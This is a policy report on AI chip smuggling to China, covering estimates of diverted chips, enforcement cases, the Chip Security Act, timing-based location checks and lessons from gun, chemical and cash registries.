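The evidence in the Hao Global case is stronger because the case ended in a plea deal. Based on that deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips that reached China. The case was part of Operation Gatekeeper, in which US authorities broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). That is about $90,000 for each of the 1,776 chips, far above the normal price, so the $160 million probably includes chips that never reached China.

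Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports that prosecutors in Florida described a sham property company that shipped 400 chips to China before authorities stopped further attempts. Some sellers do run checks. A broker calling himself William arranged an order for a Chinese appliance company, and at $120 million it was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. But the staff wanted to ensure that the equipment was properly installed, and Epoch AI still counts William's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

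The profits can be large. Another broker in Epoch AI's database bought 4,800 chips for about $180 million and resold them for $230 million. A third roughly doubled his money on about 2,000 chips.

### Purchases in public records

Some diverted chips appear in public records. Kondi's study, published in September 2026 by the Washington research group C4ADS, used Chinese government records, South-east Asian trade data and company records to look at three routes.

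Chinese universities and research institutes themselves bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. The chips were often part of large orders covering many products and suppliers, which makes them harder for US regulators to spot, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). The purchases have continued. On 16 March 2026, Beihang University, which has links to the Chinese military, announced that it had bought a workstation built on a Super Micro system, according to *Chinese universities with military links bought Super Micro servers* (2026).

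Other chips pass through third countries. Kondi identified 50 shipments from 2023 to 2025, together worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The third route is companies with opaque ownership. Her example is Megaspeed, some of whose owners may have ties to China.

These records exist partly because selling US-restricted chips is legal in China, so universities there have little reason to hide purchases from their government. But Kondi could count only chips that documents explicitly mention, and the university data covers about six months. Fifty-six chips are a tiny fraction of any estimate of total smuggling. Her study is therefore better evidence of how chips reach China than of how many do.

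### Where the figure of 450,000 comes from

Tavenner's figure of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 probably comes from Epoch AI, a research group whose median estimate for the two years is 466,000. The estimate's 90% range is 211,000 to 1,086,000.

Epoch AI also estimates smuggling in "H100-equivalents", which count a more powerful chip as more than one H100. Its median estimate is about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

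The researchers estimated the total in two ways. One starts with court cases and press investigations, which describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips (282,000 H100-equivalents). The researchers reduced this count to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increased it to account for undiscovered schemes.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on that last step. Suppose three-quarters of the Super Micro servers, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all the chips in the smaller cases reached China. The total would be about 191,000 H100-equivalents. If the reports are 80% accurate, which is Epoch AI's median assumption, the total falls to about 153,000.

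| Share of smuggling that has come to light | Estimated total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 191,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 10% | 1,530,000 |

Epoch AI's full model gives a median of about 530,000 for this method, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the simplified version produces almost the same range. But nobody has measured that rate for chips. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25%, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where detection rates are about 25% and 33%.

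The other method starts with black-market sales inside China, which the researchers estimated by multiplying the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. They assumed 38 to 150 sellers for 2024, and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller for most of the period. Reporters had found 70 to 100 distributors but spoken to only some of them. The researchers then added chips that buyers might have obtained without a dealer. This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

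The two methods roughly agree, which is encouraging, but this is limited evidence because both rely partly on the same press investigations. The researchers combined them by averaging random results from each, which narrowed the range and raised the median. The combined range may therefore be narrower than the evidence supports. The December indictment also suggests that some chips may have been counted twice. Epoch AI had treated Megaspeed and the Super Micro scheme as separate, but prosecutors now say that some of the diverted servers were for Megaspeed and its customers.

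Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were diverted in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI took much of its method for estimating the black market from that study. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, also built on it to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. That figure is close to Tavenner's, but it measures computing power rather than the number of chips.

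There is strong evidence that AI chips are smuggled on a large scale, since the known cases alone involve tens of thousands of chips, even after heavy discounting. The total is much less certain. A regulator could not use these estimates to judge whether a new rule had cut smuggling by, say, a quarter, because a change of that size would fall within the range of the estimates.

### How much BIS can investigate

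BIS had a budget of $235 million for fiscal 2026, and the request for fiscal 2027 was $450 million. The budget covers export controls on all kinds of goods, not just chips. The $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case cost more than ten times the agency's 2026 budget.

Under the Trump administration, prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations by mid-November 2026, according to the joint statement from the two departments. One of the charges, conspiring to violate export controls, carries up to 20 years in prison. The departments also say that monetary penalties in export control cases are 18 times as high as under the Biden administration. That figure covers all kinds of goods, and a few large settlements could account for much of the increase.

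Enforcement has been slower than diversion. The alleged $510 million diversion took only weeks in spring 2025, but the first indictment came ten months later. Megaspeed had been under investigation for about two years before prosecutors publicly accused anyone of smuggling on its behalf.

More money would pay for more agents and inspections, but it would not by itself give BIS earlier access to sales records or stop a buyer from putting replicas in a warehouse. This is one reason members of Congress have proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification.

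Oreskovic reported that Huang told senators diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at the level of its "customer's customer's customer". Nvidia has limited information about later sales, but it was able to inventory Megaspeed's equipment, so it can sometimes check further down the supply chain when it chooses to.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without importing any. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech, for example, gained access to 2,300 Blackwell chips that an Indonesian company operated in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. INF Tech was not on the Entity List, and the arrangement was legal.

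Chips used remotely through a cloud company don't appear in smuggling estimates, and only the company's records would identify the user. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for buyers who cannot import the chips. To control remote access, officials must monitor how companies use computing power over time, which is a larger task than checking individual shipments.

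BIS's November 2026 rule covers some of this trade. Its threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, which the 2,300 chips would reach at about 5,200 units each. Blackwell chips are rated much higher, so a seller supplying a similar project today would need a licence if it knew who would use the chips. But a cloud company can find new customers after the sale. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

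### Licensed sales to China

China can also buy some chips openly. Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful chip, to comply with earlier export rules, and China imported almost $18 billion worth between 2024 and April 2025. That was about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or a third of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling over 2024 and 2025. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence to export the H20. It relaxed the restriction in July, but China then limited imports.

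Sales of the more powerful H200 have followed a similar course. BIS relaxed its licensing policy in January 2026 and Beijing had reportedly approved sales by March, but Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips by November. US rules still allow these sales, so the volume now depends largely on Beijing and Nvidia. Meeks accuses the administration of failing to vet the H200 applications carefully.

Licensed sales may also affect smuggling. Demand for black-market chips seemed to fall when the United States relaxed the H20 restriction, according to Epoch AI, but it is unclear whether demand rose again after China limited imports.

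## Current proposals for tracking AI chips

BIS knows little about what happens to a chip after it leaves its first buyer. Several proposals would require someone to tell the government who bought the chip next, where it is, or who is using it. The reports in the table would all go to BIS or its parent, the Commerce Department.

| Proposal | Who would report | What, and when | Penalty for not reporting |
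|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, 2024 | Chip designers, then anyone who resells a chip | Each new chip, then each change of owner | Foreign companies could lose access to US suppliers and future chips |
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Commerce would decide | Possibly, any chip that fails a security check | The same as for breaking export controls |
| Customer checks, 2024 draft rule | US cloud companies | A foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, within 15 days | Fines or prison |

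### A registry with transfer reports

Convergence Analysis, a research group, assessed a proposed US chip registry in its 2024 report *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*. Designers would register their high-end chips with BIS, and anyone who resold a chip would report the transfer.

Suppose Nvidia registers a chip and sells it to a server maker in Taiwan. The server maker sells it to a distributor in Singapore, which sells it to a data centre in Malaysia. BIS could easily enforce Nvidia's report, the first in the chain, because Nvidia is an American company with few competitors. In 2024 Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market, and most other designers rented out their chips instead of selling them, so BIS would have needed to deal with only two or three companies.

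The later sales are harder to cover because both parties are foreign. Convergence Analysis found no precedent for the United States enforcing reports on transfers between two foreign organisations. It suggested expanding the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. A distributor that failed to report could then lose access to its American suppliers and to future AI chips. That threat would deter a company that regularly sells Nvidia servers, but not a shell company set up for a single shipment. Convergence Analysis also expected allies to object to American surveillance of their companies' trade.

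The president could order BIS to create the registry, but BIS would probably need more money from Congress to enforce it. Convergence Analysis thought a registry was one of the government's most likely next steps. It did not expect the government to require security features on the chips, which it considered difficult to implement. Congress has since concentrated instead on a bill that would require security checks and make a registry optional.

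Transfer reports have made more progress. In June 2025 CNAS suggested that BIS use its existing powers to require a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. BIS's November 2026 rule already requires something similar from qualifying US companies that sell to the five added countries without a licence.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by a vote of 42–0 (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, *UNANIMOUS*). In June its sponsor, Huizenga, offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

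The bill defines the chips it covers by export classification. The 2025 text, posted by the House Select Committee on China, included chips in classes 3A090 and 3A001.z, which BIS uses for advanced AI chips. The June 2026 text does not direct Commerce to cover products that companies neither design nor market for AI data centres, and it excludes chips inside the United States.

Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country. The June text allows periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, so the mechanism need not be inside the chip. It also allows checks that estimate a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer a signal. A US company that keeps continuous control of its chips could instead state periodically that they are all accounted for. Commerce could require different mechanisms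 in different regions or from different companies.

The table shows the timetable if the bill became law at the end of December 2026.

| Deadline | Date | What Commerce must or may do |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days after enactment | Late July 2027 | Tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to require |
| 270 days | Late September 2027 | Propose rules |
| One year | End of 2027 | Issue the final rule and start requiring mechanisms |
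| Two years | End of 2028 | Finish its first assessment of stronger mechanisms |
| Two years after that assessment | End of 2030 | Require stronger mechanisms, if it wants them |

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, says these deadlines are too long. The 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to require the first mechanisms. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a dishonest buyer could prepare for them. This worry is reasonable, since prosecutors say inspectors in the Super Micro case were shown replica servers.

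The duty to report diversion has changed with almost every draft. In 2025, exporters had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Because this duty depended on suspicion, an exporter could avoid it by not looking closely. The March 2026 text would make reporting more automatic by requiring companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been illegally diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair it.

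An automatic duty leaves companies less discretion, but could produce many false alarms. Suppose companies have exported 500,000 chips and smugglers have diverted 5,000 of them. If every diverted chip fails its check, and 2% of the others fail because of faults or slow networks, BIS receives 14,900 reports, only about a third of which concern diverted chips. Allowing time for repairs should raise that share, because an honest owner can usually fix a fault.

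The March version says that Commerce's final rule must include a reporting requirement, but the June version says only that it "may" include one. Under the June version, Commerce could therefore require location checks without requiring anyone to report a failed check.

Commerce would also be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of the location and current end user of each covered chip, and to make designers, sellers and distributors supply the information. This would amount to a registry of exported chips. Rehman wants the registry to be compulsory, partly because its records could later help verify an international treaty. Foundries that only make chips for other companies would not have to install security mechanisms.

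Breaking the rules would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export control law. Commerce could waive the requirements if it found that they overly burdened American competitiveness, that they went against national security interests, and that it could not use its other powers to deal with competition from foreign chips the rules don't cover. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

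The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions. Rehman wrote on 18 November that negotiations over including the Chip Security Act were still under way, with the final text due in December. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott backed including a group of chip bills in the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Opponents want the chip bills left out. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argued for passing the defence bill without measures that he thinks would harm the AI chip industry.

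### How a signal can show where a chip is not

The location check in the bill works by timing. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, which proves that the reply comes from that particular chip. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the time between message and reply sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

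maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the trusted server is in nearby Singapore. Signals travel at most about 300 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 km from the server. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because even a perfect connection would need more than 17 milliseconds for the round trip.

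If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip is at most 4,500 km from the server. It could be in Shenzhen, or in Johor on a slow network. The check can therefore rule out distant places only when the reply is fast. Checks near a border need a nearby server and a very fast connection, because the server must get a reply within one millisecond to show that a chip is within 150 km.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, favours this method. It is less precise than satellite positioning but harder to falsify, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The paper recommends combining the method with a chip registry. Knowing that a chip is within 600 km of Singapore is only useful to an official who knows where the chip is supposed to be.

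IAPS estimated that the software update might cost less than $1 million to roll out and take as little as six months, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The scheme would also need 100 to 500 trusted servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is 1% to 5% of BIS's budget for fiscal 2026. The cost could be lower, since researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips using servers rented from Google. These figures exclude the cost of the investigators BIS would need to follow up failed checks.

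### CSET's comparison

Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the options in an October 2026 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The study covered physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and systems that estimate a chip's position. These systems included satellite positioning, inference from the networks a chip connects to, and the timing method. Feldgoise described the results to Tavenner.

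The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies choose any method that passes. Statements from trusted US companies, which the Chip Security Act would allow, are not one of the five categories, so Commerce would have to decide whether they are good enough.

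The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. This is plausible because an inspector has to travel to each site, whereas one server can check many chips repeatedly. But every scenario rests on assumptions, and even millions of them can't show how often real checks would fail or how many reports BIS could investigate.

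Feldgoise said that timing-based location checks had serious limitations and that physical inspections would be a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious cases. The checks would give BIS leads and make smuggling more expensive, but he called the amount of smuggling they would deter "unknowable".

### What the industry says

Nvidia has changed its position on smuggling but not on the bill. In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, Transformer reported. On 3 December 2026 he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

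In his written statement that day, Huang said Nvidia had developed and deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. He did not explain how it works, whether customers have to use it, or when Nvidia would tell BIS about a suspicious result. No law requires Nvidia to report such results, so tracking chips this way depends on how willing the company is to investigate its own customers. Still, Fleet Intelligence makes it harder for the industry to argue that monitoring chips after sale is impossible.

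In July 2025, industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They asked for a full review of technical feasibility first, and warned that the measures might cost too much and still fail. Critics also pointed out that major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years.

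But James Petrie, a specialist in the security of computing hardware at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documents show that the necessary key is already in its processors. If so, software would be enough. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also describes methods that regulators could introduce in about a year. In November 2026, Newsroom America relayed an MIT Technology Review report that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, who backs the bill, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible.

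The current bill also gives the industry much of what it asked for. Commerce must assess costs and consult companies before it writes the rules, and the June text does not direct it to require location checks that need physical changes to the chip. After these changes, doubts about feasibility are a weak reason to reject the whole bill, though they could still be a good reason to reject a particular mechanism.

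Another objection is that tracking features could give hackers or governments a way into the chips. Nvidia has said that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any. Timing a chip's replies requires neither, since the server only has to identify which chip replied and measure how quickly. The June text specifies that the bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a block on use in certain places, or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity, but it does not prohibit Commerce from requiring them.

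Supporters also say that companies would keep the data and contact the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund made this argument about the 2025 version. The argument is less convincing now because the June text would let Commerce record the location and end user of every covered chip abroad. Foreign governments would have good reason to take that power into account, even if Commerce never used it.

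Tracking could make foreign customers less willing to buy American chips. In July 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia over location tracking and other alleged security risks in its H20 chip (Bloomberg Government, *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says*, 2025). A year later, lawmakers moved to add three export control measures aimed at China to the defence bill. Chinese officials then called the US chip curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). If buyers in other countries share these concerns, they might choose Huawei, although its chips were well behind Nvidia's when Transformer compared them in 2025.

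The Action Fund replies that location checks could increase exports. Without them, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which push customers towards Chinese suppliers, and looser rules, which let more chips leak. The bill takes up this idea by asking Commerce to suggest where it could relax export rules for chips with security mechanisms. But it does not guarantee that the rules will be relaxed, so buyers would get the monitoring first and might never get easier access.

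Neither side has good evidence about how customers would react. The reactions of buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf would be more informative than Beijing's, since Beijing has its own reasons to oppose the controls. The Commerce Department could gather some evidence by offering faster licences to buyers who accept checks and counting how many take the offer.

### Checking who rents the chips

A location check cannot show who is using a chip. A chip in Singapore would pass whether it served an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raised this problem in 2025.

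In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed adapting banks' know-your-customer rules for companies that rent out computing power. These companies would verify the identity of customers who use more than a set amount, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. The threshold would change over time so that it covered developers of the most advanced AI models but not ordinary customers. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over controlling chip sales, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a seller cannot take back a chip.

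The Biden administration took up part of the idea. An executive order in October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to write reporting rules, and the department published a draft in January 2024. Under the draft, US cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to identify their foreign customers. If a company learned that a foreign customer was training a large model that could be used in cyberattacks, it would have had 15 days to report it. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, before Commerce had finalized the rule.

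The draft would have missed some of the trade that now worries officials. INF Tech used Blackwell chips in Jakarta that belonged to an Indonesian company. That company was not an American cloud provider, so it would not have had to report unless it was reselling an American company's service.

BIS has since added customer checks to its rules for selling chips. Companies applying to send H200s to China must address who will use them remotely, but the Institute for Security and Technology warns that the H200 conditions are difficult to audit once the chips are in China. The November 2026 rule on remote access also makes the seller responsible for checking customers, though the seller may deal with the data centre only once. Egan and Heim wanted to give this duty to the cloud company, which can see how much computing power each customer uses every month.

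## What the regimes have in common and which features would carry over to chips

The volumes in the table come from different years. For Canada, the only usable figure is the total number of guns on the registry.

| Regime | What triggers a record | Who holds the data | Volume | Main evasion | Best evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US gun dealers' records | Every sale by a shop | The dealer, until ATF asks | 614,995 traces (fiscal 2024) | Straw buyers, private resale | About 75% of traces name the first buyer |
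| US National Firearms Act | Making or transferring a listed weapon | ATF | 1.4 million applications (fiscal 2025) | Unregistered conversion devices | No count of crimes with registered weapons |
| Canadian long-gun registry | Owning or transferring a gun | Federal government | 7.4 million guns, including handguns (2009) | Not registering | Gun deaths fell, but with no comparison group |
| New Zealand gun registry | A 2028 deadline, or an earlier sale | Government regulator | About 283,000 guns added (May 2025 to June 2026) | Waiting, or not registering | None yet |
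| US pseudoephedrine limits | Every retail sale | Shops, or a shared database | 15.5 million purchases in 11 states (2011) | Smurfing | Sales limits cut the number of labs by 36% |
| Pre-export notification | A planned export | Governments, through PEN Online | 34,400 notices (year to November 2024) | Unlisted chemicals | Single cases, such as three tons of a fentanyl precursor |
| Cash reports | Over $10,000 in a day | FinCEN | 21.5 million (fiscal 2025) | Structuring | Agencies opened 5.4% of ten years' reports |
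| Suspicion reports | A bank's judgement | FinCEN | 4.8 million (fiscal 2025) | Banks that don't look | Each starts about 40 times as many tax-agency investigations as a cash report |

### Where records work

Records are most reliable near the first few sellers. Gun makers can often answer a trace from their own sales data, and closing two chemical suppliers in 1995 disrupted the methamphetamine market far more than checking shoppers did later. AI chips have even fewer first sellers. Convergence Analysis counted only two or three American companies that would have to register new chips. That number may grow a little because Google was due to start selling its own AI chips, called TPUs, to outside customers in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

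The records become less accurate with each resale. ATF argues for discarding old gun records because older guns are more likely to have been resold outside the licensed trade. If sellers report 90% of chip sales, a registry will name the right holder 90% of the time after one sale, 81% after two and 66% after four (0.9⁴). The usual route from designer to end user that Feldgoise described involves four sales. The registry would be less accurate than this for smuggled chips, because smugglers are the people most likely to skip a report.

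Records also do little unless someone checks them. Agencies never open most cash reports, importing governments leave many chemical notices unread, and ATF rarely inspects gun dealers. Convergence Analysis predicted that a global chip registry would probably reduce smuggling immediately, but none of the older regimes offers good evidence for such a quick effect. An immediate drop is plausible only if buyers expect BIS to check the entries against the chips.

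### Identifying each chip

Police often misidentify the guns they want traced. Chips have an advantage here because software can ask a running chip to identify itself.

In the chip version, the designer would send BIS each chip's serial number at manufacture, along with the information needed to verify the chip's electronic signature. The server maker would then record which chips it put in which server. An inspector could check the chip's signature instead of relying on the sticker, which someone may have loosened with heat and moved.

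Recording an identity is easier than locating a chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America, but that objection is about locating chips.

The rules would also have to define what counts as one chip. Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell processors by October 2025, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data treats this as 3 million, because each Blackwell package contains two pieces of silicon and Huang was counting both. If Nvidia registered the pieces and server makers reported packages, half of the chips would appear to be missing. Canada's trouble with overlong gun forms is also a reason to keep chip forms short.

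### Starting with new chips

Like Canada's gun registry, a chip registry would start with a large untracked stock. According to Huang's figures, Nvidia had shipped about 7 million chips of its two latest generations outside China by October 2025.

Old chips lose importance much faster than old guns. A 30-year-old rifle is still about as dangerous as a new one, but AI chips typically last three to six years, and newer chips soon exceed them in total computing power. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

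If this growth continued, a registry that covered only new chips would soon include most of the computing power ever sold. Counting the past year's sales as 1 unit of computing power, all earlier sales add up to about 0.7 units at the same growth rate, and the next two years would add 2.5 and 6.25 units. After two years, the registry would therefore cover about 84% of the total (8.75 out of 10.4 units).

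The registry would cover a smaller share of chips by number, because much of the growth comes from more powerful chips. BIS could fill part of the gap by asking designers for their past sales records, which would at least identify the first buyers. Each year of delay adds more untracked chips than the year before, so starting the registry early matters more than making it complete.

### Notice before a resale

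Most of the regimes record a sale when it happens or afterwards. The National Firearms Act made the parties wait for approval, but ATF's recent processing times show that the wait does not have to be long, except during a government shutdown.

Chip buyers can tolerate a short wait better than most buyers because they spend millions of dollars at a time and need to prepare space, cooling and electricity before the servers arrive. A reseller could send BIS the serial numbers, the buyer's name and the destination ten days before delivery. For an established buyer, the sale could go ahead unless BIS objected, which is how PEN Online works. For a new company or a high-risk country, BIS could make the seller wait for a positive answer, as China does for some chemical exports.

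BIS would need something to compare the notice with. For some drug precursors, officials can look at the importing country's estimate of its yearly needs. For chips, BIS could look at the buyer's electricity supply. Nvidia's B300 chip draws up to 1,400 watts, according to Epoch AI, so 10,000 of them need up to 14 megawatts. The whole data centre typically needs about twice as much, or 28 megawatts. If the buyer's only site has a 5-megawatt connection, most of the chips must be going somewhere else.

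The same check would have cast doubt on the orders in the Super Micro case. BIS should get the figure from the electricity supplier if it can, because the buyer has a reason to exaggerate, as may have happened with Romania's ephedrine estimate.

### Unusual orders

A large chip order, like a large handgun order, is a weak warning sign by itself. But officials can investigate a few thousand chip buyers much more closely than millions of gun buyers.

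Alerts also have to combine purchases from different sellers. A straw buyer could order 200 chips from each of three distributors, none of which would see anything odd. BIS could add up each buyer's orders, as the pharmacy database NPLEx does for cold medicine. It could then look for buyers that are only a few months old, share an address or a director with other buyers, or order more chips than they can power.

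Avellar suggests that exporters use software to search company filings for hidden links to restricted firms. This can screen a buyer before the sale, but it can't monitor what the buyer does later.

The extra reporting can be limited to certain places. FinCEN requires reports on smaller cash transactions only in parts of the Mexican border region. BIS could likewise ask for more detailed reports in the five countries with extra licence requirements, without burdening sellers elsewhere.

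### Losses and closures

US gun dealers must report missing guns promptly, but only once they notice the loss. Data centre operators should notice missing chips sooner, because their management software can list the chips that are running at any moment. A chip rule could therefore require a monthly electronic count, as well as a report within 48 hours of discovering that chips are missing. Chips in storage or under repair would need a manual check.

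The 2025 text of the Chip Security Act posted by the House Select Committee on China required the export licence holder to report diversion, but that company may be thousands of miles from the chip. It would make more sense to put the first duty to report on whoever holds the chip.

Requiring owners to report lost chips would make smuggling riskier, even though smugglers won't file honest reports. Someone who has diverted 400 chips would have to either report them missing, which would attract attention, or leave a false entry that an inspector could find. Repeated losses would also stand out, as they do among gun dealers.

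ATF relies heavily on the files of gun dealers that have closed. Closed companies are a bigger problem for chips than for guns, because a smuggler can set up a company for a single order and dissolve it afterwards, while many gun shops operate for decades.

A chip reseller that goes out of business could be required to hand over its records within 30 days, as a gun dealer is. It would also have to report where each chip still registered in its name had gone.

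A shell company would probably ignore a requirement to hand over its records when it closes. BIS should therefore collect the important details at each sale, so that little information is lost when a company disappears. It could also refuse licences to the directors of a company that closed without accounting for its chips. The records should be searchable from the start, unlike ATF's scanned images.

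### Checking 60 chips

Inspectors can detect missing chips at a site by checking a random sample instead of counting every chip. If 5% of the registered chips are missing, a serial number picked at random has a 95% chance of belonging to a chip that is in place. The chance that 60 such picks are all in place is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so checking 60 serial numbers has about a 95% chance of revealing at least one missing chip.

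The size of the site makes almost no difference, so sixty checks work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 1,000. The share of chips missing matters much more. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, an inspector would need 29 checks if 10% were missing, 299 if 1% were, and about 3,000 if 0.1% were. Random checks are therefore good at finding large diversions but often miss small thefts.

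The calculation assumes that the serial numbers are genuine, so the inspector has to verify each chip's electronic signature. An inspector who only read the labels might not detect replicas, however many they checked.

It also assumes that the owner can't hide the missing chips from the sample. The inspector must pick serial numbers from BIS's registry, since a list from the owner could leave out the missing chips. The owner must not be able to declare some racks off limits or borrow chips from another site before the inspector arrives, so the visit should be unannounced.

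Rehman, who criticised the Chip Security Act's "periodic" audits, points out that nuclear inspections already include surprise visits. Many of the sites that hold chips are abroad, so BIS would need buyers to agree to such visits as a condition of the sale, and it would usually need the host government's cooperation too.

The sampled chips must also be spread across many servers, because smugglers usually take whole servers, each with perhaps eight chips. Suppose 5% of the servers are missing and the inspector saves time by checking every chip in eight servers. That covers 64 chips but amounts to only eight independent checks, so the chance of finding a missing server falls to 34% (1 − 0.95⁸). Checking one chip in each of 60 servers raises it back to 95%.

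One missing chip doesn't prove diversion. If an honest owner has sent 1% of its chips away for repair without updating the registry, an inspector who checks 60 chips will find at least one missing 45% of the time. The inspector needs to ask for repair records and check more chips if the explanation is poor.

Choosing the right site may be harder than choosing the right chips. Tavenner cites an estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips. That would be 5% to 6% of the roughly 8 million AI chips that Nvidia shipped in 2024 and 2025, based on Epoch AI's sales estimates and assuming that the last quarter of 2025 matched the one before.

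Smugglers take a larger share of the chips from some data centres than from others. If 5% of sites had shipped all their chips to China and the rest none, a check at any one of those sites would reveal the smuggling, but inspectors who visited 20 sites at random would have a 36% chance of missing them all (0.95²⁰).

BIS would do better to send inspectors where other evidence suggests a problem. Avellar recommends using cheap timing-based location checks first, then a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong. Timing checks reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, so BIS would have to rely on the registry for warnings about those chips. Video is easier to fake than a visit, particularly now that AI can generate a convincing feed.

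Avellar also suggests that BIS could accredit private auditors to do some of the work, though no such system exists yet. If owners chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors might be reluctant to find problems, so BIS should probably assign them.

### How many reports a year

A registry's workload depends on the number of chips, how often they change hands, and how many chips each report covers. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia and AMD shipped about 5 million AI chips in the year to September 2025. Google and Amazon kept most of their chips in their own data centres. Together with Huawei, these four companies shipped about 2.7 million chips in the third quarter of 2025, a rate of about 11 million a year.

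Around half of Nvidia's AI chip revenue comes from five large cloud and internet companies, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip owners. If their chips change hands twice, from Nvidia to a server maker and then to the owner, and all other chips change hands four times, the average is three. At that rate, 5 million chips would produce about 15 million transfers a year, compared with the roughly 19 million guns Americans bought each year in 2020 and 2021.

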